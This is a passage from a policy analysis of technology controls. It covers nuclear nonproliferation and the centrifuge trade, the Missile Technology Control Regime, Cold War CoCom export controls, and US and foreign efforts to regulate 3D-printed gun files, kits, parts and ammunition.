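No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so readers would still have needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares nuclear material with AI chips, concludes that a wrongdoer with access to the science would not seriously undermine nuclear controls.

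That is truer of bomb designs than of knowledge about making the material. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes a contractor's conclusion that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, even for a relatively underdeveloped country. In 1960 the United States began persuading Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify centrifuge research and restrict exports. The policy lasted, but in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its first bombs.

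### Whether scarcity deserves the credit

Kennedy's warning is a poor counterfactual because it may have been too pessimistic. More specific forecasts are more useful, such as those in a 1957 CIA memorandum that the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann quotes in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). The CIA expected France and Sweden to start producing weapons, West Germany to follow France, and China and Japan to start programmes within a decade. It thought Israel might also get a bomb eventually. France, China and Israel built nuclear weapons, but Sweden, West Germany and Japan did not, though they were among the most technically capable countries in the world. A shortage of material can't easily explain why those three stopped.

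Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that technology controls stopped being a serious barrier decades ago. Kemp concludes that nearly all countries could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could block. It is also very hard to detect. A few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and make enough uranium for a bomb each year. Kemp thought such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

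Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that the study found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Most of the countries that could have built a weapon did not. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that governments should therefore work on the reasons countries want the bomb, such as fear of attack and a desire for status. Kemp thinks the remaining practical difficulty is organisational. Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they ran their research programmes badly.

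The countries most determined to get a bomb have often behaved as if Kemp were wrong. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, observed that few of them had managed without foreign equipment, materials and technology. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran all bought abroad, although smuggling exposed them to foreign intelligence services. They may have thought buying was faster than making everything at home. But if buying saved years, making it harder could delay a program by years, even if it could not stop a capable country forever.

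Kemp's evidence is also about governments. A terrorist group can't run a research programme for ten years without being found, so it would probably have to steal fissile material or get it from a state. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had chemists and plenty of money, and looked into mining uranium in Australia in 1993, but it ended up using nerve gas. The scarcity of fissile material has probably hindered such groups much more than it has hindered industrial countries.

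### Sanctions that countries avoided

The best-known alternative explanation is that countries gave up the bomb to avoid punishment. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Brown University, reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. He credits American policy with much of the change.

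Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that selection bias makes American sanctions look less effective than they are. Countries with a lot to lose from sanctions don't start a nuclear weapons programme, so the United States mainly sanctions countries that have already decided they can withstand them. Once a country had started a programme, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, or 14%.

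Suppose 30 countries want a bomb. The threat of sanctions keeps 20 of them from starting, and actual sanctions stop one of the other ten. The recorded success rate would be 10%, but the policy would have stopped 21 of the 30, or 70%. To estimate the real effect, a researcher has to include countries that never had a programme.

Miller studied data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. After the threat of American punishment became credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan had started their weapons programs before then, probably without expecting to be punished, and stopped under American pressure. Pakistan and North Korea, which had less to lose or wanted a bomb more, continued.

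The reviewers of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, largely accept that the threats worked but question how much of the decline the threats explain. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales at about the same time. Fuhrmann adds that the treaty had taken effect only six years before 1976, so the statistics may attribute some of the treaty's effect to American laws. Miller still found a similar pattern after accounting for whether each country had joined the treaty, but the treaty could also have changed expectations for all countries, including those that stayed out. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which restrained its allies and so made it easier for the United States to restrain others.

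American protection makes the causes even harder to separate. Japan and the members of NATO have had less need for their own bomb because the United States promised to defend them, but that promise also gives them something to lose. Miller counts American troops in a country as a sign of dependence, which makes it hard to tell whether the country was reassured by the troops or afraid of losing them. The timing favours Miller's explanation, since many of these alliances were decades old by 1976, but the promise of protection probably mattered throughout.

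Norms may also have helped. Kemp notes that the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for eliminating nuclear weapons, and that many countries now see giving them up as part of being a responsible member of the international community. But countries with no interest in the bomb were the most willing to join the treaty, so a low rate of weapons programmes among its members doesn't show that joining changed their minds.

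### Delay and second thoughts

The two sides of this dispute may be describing parts of the same process. Lisa Koch, a political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Decisions* that leaders repeatedly choose whether to speed up or scale back a nuclear weapons programme, rather than deciding once to build a bomb and then racing to finish it. In Koch's account, the international constraints on them became stricter after 1964 and again after 1974. The evidence is thin for some of the countries Koch studied, partly because secret programmes leave few reliable records.

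If leaders keep reconsidering whether to build nuclear weapons, controls that only delay a programme can end up preventing it from succeeding. A programme that takes 20 years instead of 5 has to survive more budgets, changes of government and offers from abroad, and the country may lose interest before it succeeds. Supply controls would then deserve part of the credit, even if the country gave up for political reasons.

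Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also makes a secret weapons effort more likely to be noticed and gives other countries more ways to apply pressure. For example, if a country buys its reactors and fuel abroad, its suppliers can cut off both.

### The Khan network

Khan used stolen designs to equip Pakistan, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network used companies and workshops in several countries, so no single government saw the whole business. Blackford (2005) says that Malaysia and South Africa did not properly enforce nuclear export controls while the network operated there. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya. Blackford also blames poor information sharing and the lack of checks on how buyers used dual-use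 equipment.

Braun and Chyba saw the network as a serious challenge to any policy that relied on the established suppliers. Countries that had recently acquired the technology could now trade designs and parts with one another. North Korea, for example, was selling missiles to Iran and Pakistan. Export controls in Europe and the United States could not stop that trade directly.

The customers got less for their money than this suggests. Alexander Montgomery argues in *Ringing in Proliferation* that Iran, North Korea and Libya were neither as determined nor as advanced as the alarm over the network implied. Libya had bought thousands of centrifuge parts and drawings of a working bomb, but poor organisation delayed its programme, and it had made no weapons material by the time it gave the programme up in December 2003. By then Libya had reason to stop: American and British agents had intercepted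 a shipment of parts two months earlier, and the government wanted an end to sanctions.

Iran made better use of what it bought. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Iran's secret enrichment programme had run for more than 15 years without inspectors finding it when outsiders revealed it in August 2002. But Iran had started with foreign blueprints and parts, and by then was still only building its two main plants. The case supports Kemp's claim that centrifuges are easy to hide more than the claim that they are easy to build, which evidently was not true for Iran.

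### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest failure. It was a member of the treaty, had its own uranium and built a reactor that could produce plutonium. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found evidence that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze production at the reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

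The inspectors had therefore given more than a decade's warning, but other governments had no acceptable way to act on it. North Korea traded little with the United States, so it had little to lose from American sanctions. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. The freeze probably delayed the bomb by several years, but it didn't last long enough for the North Korean government to change its mind about building one.

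### Force and the Iranian stockpile

Elsewhere, countries have used force to do what inspections and export rules could not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors backed by the United Nations Security Council dismantled a much larger secret programme that Iraq had built since the bombing. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* also lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations among the methods states use to prevent or delay weapons programmes. Iran has suffered all of them, so its record can't show how well the treaty and supplier rules would have worked without force.

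In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. Miller (2019) warned that sanctions would remain useful only if countries that made a deal could expect prompt and meaningful relief. A government has less reason to give in if it expects the sanctions to continue anyway.

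Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, form or location.

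The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but may have missed another one. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), based on a confidential agency report from November 2026, says the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted. Even a small surviving plant would matter, because uranium enriched to 60% needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

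Bombing is much better at destroying large plants than at finding what they have already produced. A few hundred kilograms of uranium fit on a truck. The war of 2026 was partly over Iran's nuclear programme, but inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In July the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). In November he said the agency did not know where it was.

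Iran is not known to have built a nuclear weapon, some four decades after it began its enrichment programme. Export controls, sanctions, sabotage, bombing and Iran's own decisions about how far to go all probably contributed to the delay. But the attacks left outsiders unable to see most of the programme, and they may have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded in November 2026 that Iran let inspectors back in, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports. Iran now ties their return to a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026).

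## Missile technology and Cold War export controls: supplier agreements and outsiders

Western governments relied mainly on export rules to limit the spread of missiles and to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, whereas nuclear controls also include a treaty and inspectors. They made supplier agreements, similar to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries that produce a technology promise one another not to sell it to certain buyers. Those buyers keep looking for a willing seller because they have not agreed to go without the technology.

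Every member of a supplier agreement gives up sales, and any capable producer outside it can make those sales instead. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* warned that stricter enforcement among members would mostly raise the profits of missile suppliers outside the agreement. Members can also cheat, and when one does, the others have a reason to start selling too.

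### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Several events around 1980 alarmed American officials. According to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994), South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and a German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members.

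The MTCR divides exports into two categories. Category I includes any rocket, cruise missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with its major components. Members start from a strong presumption against these exports, and they have agreed not to export the factories that make them at all. Category II covers equipment and materials that could help build a Category I system but mostly have other uses. Members judge those exports case by case.

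According to an American negotiator quoted in Spector's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018), the regime's payload threshold was set at 500 kilograms because a fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about that much, and its range threshold at 300 kilometres because that was the shortest range that would matter strategically in the regions where the negotiators thought someone might use a nuclear weapon. In 1992 and 1993 members extended the rules to chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter. They kept both thresholds but agreed to presume against exporting any missile they believed was intended for such weapons.

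The agreement is voluntary. It has no inspectors, permanent staff or penalties, and each government interprets the rules for itself. Punishment comes from individual countries, mainly the United States, which has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese firms for helping the Iranian and North Korean missile programmes.

### Condor II and the outsiders

The MTCR's best-known success is Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together until 1990. Karp recalls in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review written 25 years after the regime began, that the worst offenders in 1987 were Western European countries willing to sell Iraq large rocket engines. Several of their neighbours and allies were founding members, and most of Western Europe had joined within a few years, which left projects like Condor II with far fewer suppliers.

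Each of the three partners also had its own reasons for abandoning Condor II. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu argues that domestic politics and a calmer region mattered at least as much in Argentina. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid and was at peace with Israel. Iraq left to build its own missiles, and dismantling that programme took a war and years of United Nations inspections. Companies from member states had helped Iraq, which in 2002 named nine American firms, seven British and one French among its suppliers of missile technology.

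Spector accepts that outside events contributed to nearly all the MTCR's successes, but thinks a shared standard helped diplomats use those events. Membership was also a useful reward. Brazil, which had ended two missile programmes, joined in 1995 after the United States agreed to help with its space rockets.

North Korea had little interest in that kind of reward. It is widely thought to have acquired the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, through Egypt around 1980. About a dozen countries had Scuds by 1987, and Karp says the MTCR's negotiators had already given up on stopping their spread. North Korea later produced the Nodong, which has a range of about 1,000 kilometres. Graham and Mistry (2006), in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, report that the Nodong became the basis for Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan were all outside the MTCR.

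Karp cites an analysis suggesting that North Korea's missile exports relied until recently on supplies and technology from Russia, which had been a member since 1995. China, which never joined, promised in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to stop missile exports, but Chinese firms kept selling missile technology. Sources disagree about whether China sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send them as a success, but Karp and Sidhu both report that China sent them.

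Admitting an outsider removes a rival supplier but adds a member that may want looser rules. The United States vetoed China's membership in 2004, partly because it feared having to dilute the standards. Karp thinks this was a lost opportunity, since the MTCR had made allowances for almost every new member. Sidhu, by contrast, thinks admitting Russia and Ukraine lowered the entry standards and made agreement harder.

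### Delay, and its limits

Mistry (2003) concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may temporarily weaken a country's determination to build ballistic missiles but can't prevent it from eventually building them. The delay is longest for advanced missiles. According to Graham and Mistry, North Korea deployed the Nodong after a single test flight because most of the technology was already proven. Multistage missiles almost always fail their first tests, so developing them takes more time and parts.

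As with nuclear weapons, some governments changed their minds during the delay. Karp counts about a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four a quarter-century later. But controls can also strengthen a government's resolve. India justified part of its missile programme by saying it needed to make components that embargoes might deny it.

Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, tested the MTCR's effect with data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. Norms arising from the MTCR made countries less likely to acquire ballistic missiles, but having neighbours with missiles increased the likelihood by more. The data include only the MTCR's first ten years, when the Cold War was also ending, so the MTCR may not account for all of the reduction. The finding about neighbours helps explain why the MTCR did so little in the Middle East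 and South Asia, where several countries already had missiles aimed at one another.

### Drones and an ageing threshold

The 1987 rules covered cruise missiles and drones, but members never restricted them as firmly as ballistic missiles. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, count three countries with cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 in 2021, plus one armed group. A cruise missile is essentially a small pilotless aircraft, so many of its parts have ordinary uses in aviation. Small jet engines and precise guidance were once serious obstacles, but they are now available to many more countries and even to insurgents such as the Houthis in Yemen.

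Better guidance also made 500 kilograms a poor measure of danger. A drone that can hit a particular transformer or parked aircraft doesn't need a heavy warhead. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used extensively against Ukraine, carries roughly 50 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres and contains many commercial electronic parts. Iran is not a member of the regime. Members must require a licence to export a drone with that range, whatever it carries, but they need not presume against the sale unless they suspect the drone is meant for weapons of mass destruction.

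The threshold also restricted aircraft that members wanted to sell. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone used for surveillance and air strikes, fell into Category I, so the United States had to treat a friendly government's request for one much like a request for a nuclear-capable missile. China could sell its drones without that restriction. The United States proposed looser rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, but it didn't get the consent of every other member, which changes require. In July 2020 it began treating some of these drones as Category II without their agreement. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

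On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. An American official told Reuters that the United States wanted to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, so the United States was responding to competition from both inside and outside the agreement.

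*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes the change and argues that supplying partners with more American missiles and drones would improve security. Alberque and Wright had warned in 2021 that unilateral reinterpretations probably began a broader retreat from the presumption of denial. Selling a slow surveillance drone probably adds little to the nuclear danger the threshold was meant to address. The greater risk is that other exporters will now reinterpret the rules for the weapons they want to sell.

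### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) had a much broader task. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep militarily useful technology, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how CoCom worked. Members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, and their decisions applied to all members at the same time, so no country lost business by acting first. A government could request an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use.

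Cold War export controls worked fairly well in the 1960s, when the lists of restricted goods were narrow. As relations with the Soviet Union improved in the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of Western technology. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

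In the most notorious violation, two companies in member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg, supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. NATO then found the submarines much harder to track. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. Toshiba Machine had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The French government later said that its firms' machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that the committee didn't work very well.

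### How much CoCom delayed

The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither shows how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without CoCom. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* says there is little hard evidence on how well the controls worked.

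Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying new technology put their output at risk. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. Export controls may look more effective than they are if the target country can't make good use of the machines it does obtain.

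CoCom also strained the alliances it depended on. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and applied them to European companies too. Western European governments were working with the Soviet Union on a pipeline, and told their firms to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union.

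### Whether China is a harder target

Lind and Mastanduno argue that a similar effort against China, of which today's chip rules are the main part, will be harder. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly and accounted for little of their trade. Even the whole Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, accounted for at most 10%. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals their industries need. CoCom has no equivalent today, so the United States negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile. Chinese firms are also much better than Soviet ones were at learning from foreign technology.

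*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for that last point. In 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses, and the study compares these with products that narrowly escaped the rule. Affected Chinese firms sharply reduced their imports of the restricted products, but increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. The study shows that the rule encouraged innovation, but more patents don't necessarily mean that the firms could make what they used to import, so it doesn't show that the rule backfired.

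Supporters of controls read the history differently. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, which predates Lind and Mastanduno's article, argues that export controls were critical to the West's success against the Soviet Union. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* includes a defence of current controls that accepts their cost to American companies but argues that what matters is whether those companies stay ahead of their rivals. It sees the main danger as foreign competitors selling China what American firms can't.

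That defence answers the complaint about lost sales, but it also makes success depend on the allied cooperation that Lind and Mastanduno expect to weaken. The stronger reply is that, as they concede, the United States and its close partners still make most of the advanced technology in question. While that lasts, controls can delay China, even if they can't keep it behind permanently.

### When supplier agreements work

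Missile controls and CoCom both worked best when few countries could make the product and those countries feared the same buyer. Even these conditions are not enough if the control threshold stops matching the danger. The threshold can be too high, as it was for small, accurate drones. It can also be too low, as in the 1980s, when the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that, according to *The Economist*, anybody could buy in a thousand different places. Members lost sales and goodwill under such rules, which denied the buyer little.

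A threshold is easier to maintain when the technology changes slowly. Uranium enriched to 90% is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1945, whereas a computer advanced enough to restrict in one decade may be ordinary in the next. Members of supplier agreements therefore have to keep revising their control lists, and the MTCR's members must all agree to each change.

Overly strict export controls can also create outside suppliers, which an agreement most needs to avoid. Lind and Mastanduno report that strict American rules on satellite technology encouraged foreign manufacturers to design products without American parts. Between 1998 and 2005, American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41%.

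## 3D-printed guns: a free file that still needs physical parts

The members of CoCom and the missile regime could withhold a milling machine or a rocket engine because someone had to build and ship it. A 3D-printed gun begins as a computer file that is free to copy or send abroad, but the finished gun still needs ammunition and usually some metal parts. American authorities have tried to control the file since 2013, with very little success. Controlling the physical parts looks more promising, though the evidence is thin.

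A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, often in plastic. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) quotes an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some now cost only a few hundred dollars.

### The Liberator files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes homemade guns, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May the State Department told the group to take them down, arguing that posting the files where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence.

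Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded its designs hundreds of thousands of times, according to The Washington Times (2016). More than three years later, all the removed files were still circulating on sites such as The Pirate Bay, as Judge Davis noted in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

The order was an export control and was never meant to keep Americans from making guns. Federal law let them make an unregistered gun for their own use, provided they didn't pass it on. Like the encryption rules, the order also affected people at home, because taking a file off a public website removes it for everyone. It had more effect on designs that had not leaked yet. Defense Distributed asked for permission to post its newer files and kept them offline while it waited.

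In 2015 the organisation sued, arguing that the government was censoring speech. An appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the rules while the case continued. It held that the trial judge could reasonably give national security more weight than the plaintiffs' rights, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

In April 2018 the government was still arguing in court that printed guns posed unique threats to national security. It then abruptly settled and agreed to let the files go online, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the release. In 2019 a federal judge in Washington State set aside the settlement's measures because the State Department had not given Congress 30 days' notice or explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

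The government tried again in January 2020 by moving control of the files to the Commerce Department, but another court order delayed the move until May 2021. The states had argued that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Under the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), however, publishers still need a licence before posting a file that software can turn into instructions for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, with little or no further work.

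None of these changes made gun files hard to find. The State Department had restrained one publisher that was willing to obey, while anonymous users kept sharing the files that publisher had already released.

### New Jersey and functional code

New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018. The company took its files off the web and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, the state made it a crime to send code for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gunmaker. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States, as well as New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence.

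The New Jersey law therefore changed the behaviour of a company with a known address and a lot to lose. An anonymous person sharing the same files has less reason to screen anyone.

Defense Distributed also challenged the law as a restriction on speech. On 12 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the constitution's protection of speech can cover computer code, as the judges in Bernstein's encryption case had held, but not purely functional code that nobody writes or uses to express anything. She gave the example of a bank robbery, which may teach others how to rob banks but isn't speech. Courts have to examine what kind of code is at issue, who is communicating with whom, and what the recipient does with it.

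The court did not rule that gun files are purely functional. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file without explaining how they worked or which of them the law restricted. Some were plain text documents about gun laws, which New Jersey lets anyone share. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, but it declined. A publisher that could show how people read and discuss its code might do better. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code.

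In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the Constitution covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

### What the file leaves out

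Economists use the term "complements" for things that people need to use together. A gun file's complements include a printer, some skill, ammunition and, for most designs, metal parts.

Suppose 100,000 people have the file and 1 in 100 would make a gun if they could. If only 1 in 20 of those 1,000 people can get ammunition, 50 end up with a gun they can fire. Taking the file off one website hardly changes that number, because people who want the file can download it elsewhere. But if stricter sales rules cut the share who can get ammunition to 1 in 100, the number falls to 10. The real figure would probably be higher, since anyone determined enough to make a gun will also try harder to find ammunition.

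American law has made most of the physical parts that a printed gun needs easy to get. Davis explains that only one part of an AR-15 rifle, the lower receiver, legally counts as a firearm. Buying it may require a background check, but people can usually buy the barrel, magazine and other parts anonymously. Defense Distributed's files let people print the receiver, the one part that the law restricted, at home.

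### Kits and recovered guns

Americans could also get an untraceable gun by buying a kit of parts and finishing it at home. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule for kits that buyers can readily turn into a working gun. According to Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the rule requires sellers to have a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and make sure the guns have serial numbers.

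The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Howe, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, notes that the justices left room for challenges over particular products. Kits that take special tools or expertise to assemble may fall outside the rule. The case was about what Congress meant by a firearm, so it did not raise the free-speech questions that have complicated efforts to control files. Kits are also easier to police than files, because a seller has to take payment and ship a parcel for every gun.

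Police across the United States sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News. Federal counts were roughly 19,300 in 2021 and 25,800 in 2022, so the number grew by about a third in the year the rule took effect and by about 7% the year after.

That slowdown is weak evidence that the rule had begun to work. The rule applied only from August 2022, and kits sold before then can turn up at crime scenes for years. Several states and cities were also restricting kits or suing their makers. The totals also depend on how many guns police find, how often they report them and how well they recognise homemade ones.

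The totals also don't separate printed guns from kit-built ones, and the 2022 rule mainly targeted kits. If some people who could no longer buy a kit printed a gun instead, the rule could have reduced kit-built guns much more than the total shows. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) reports that police in California are recovering a growing number of printed guns. This may be because people switched from kits to printing, because printers have become cheaper and better, or because officers have learned what to look for.

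### Where ordinary guns are scarce

Britain, Australia and Japan restrict much of what American law lets people buy freely. In Britain, people generally need a police certificate for most guns, their main metal parts and their ammunition, and the certificate limits how much ammunition they may keep. Australia and Japan also restrict ammunition to people with a licence or permit, while American federal law requires no licence to buy it.

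A 2014 case in Japan shows how these restrictions can matter. Police arrested a college employee who had printed several guns at home. They found that at least two of the guns could fire live rounds, but they found no ammunition. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

In 2019 a British court convicted a London student of making a gun with a 3D printer, which police described as the first such conviction in the country. New South Wales in Australia restricts the files as well as the parts. Possessing files for making a gun has been a crime there since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but police have continued to find printed guns.

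Controls on parts and ammunition don't stop everyone. In July 2022 a man killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun and ammunition he had made himself. The gun was not 3D-printed, so stopping the spread of gun files would have made no difference. Japan's gun laws, like most, can save many lives even if a few people break them, but a single violation may be enough to kill a political leader.

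We can't tell from these cases how much the controls on parts have achieved. All three countries had much less gun crime than the United States long before anyone could print a gun, and nobody knows how many printed guns police have missed. The Japanese arrest does illustrate how a person can have the file and a working gun but no ammunition.

Scarcity also affects how many people want to print a gun. Where ordinary guns are easy to buy, most people have no reason to spend time making a worse one. More criminals and hobbyists have a reason to try where guns are scarce, but ammunition and metal parts are harder to find there too. A low number of printed guns may therefore mean either that controls are working or that people can easily buy better guns.

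People in the United States probably make little use of printed guns mainly because they have better options. EFF, the digital-rights group that also campaigned against the encryption controls, says that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercially made guns. Even the 27,500 privately made guns of 2023 were a small share of the several hundred thousand guns that American authorities trace each year. Rebels in Myanmar seem to have made a similar choice. After the 2021 coup, some of them printed guns because they had few others, but they reportedly relied on printed guns less once they had captured or bought military rifles.

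The substitution effect is weaker for people who can't pass a background check or who want a gun without a serial number. It is weaker still for parts that turn a pistol into a machine gun, which ordinary buyers can't get legally. A 3D-printed gun can also work well enough to kill someone. Police say the man who killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 probably used one.

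### Printers that refuse gun files

Since the files can't be recalled, some states are targeting the printers instead. About a third of American states already ban or regulate homemade guns. In May 2026 New York became the first to require that printers block attempts to make guns. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material.

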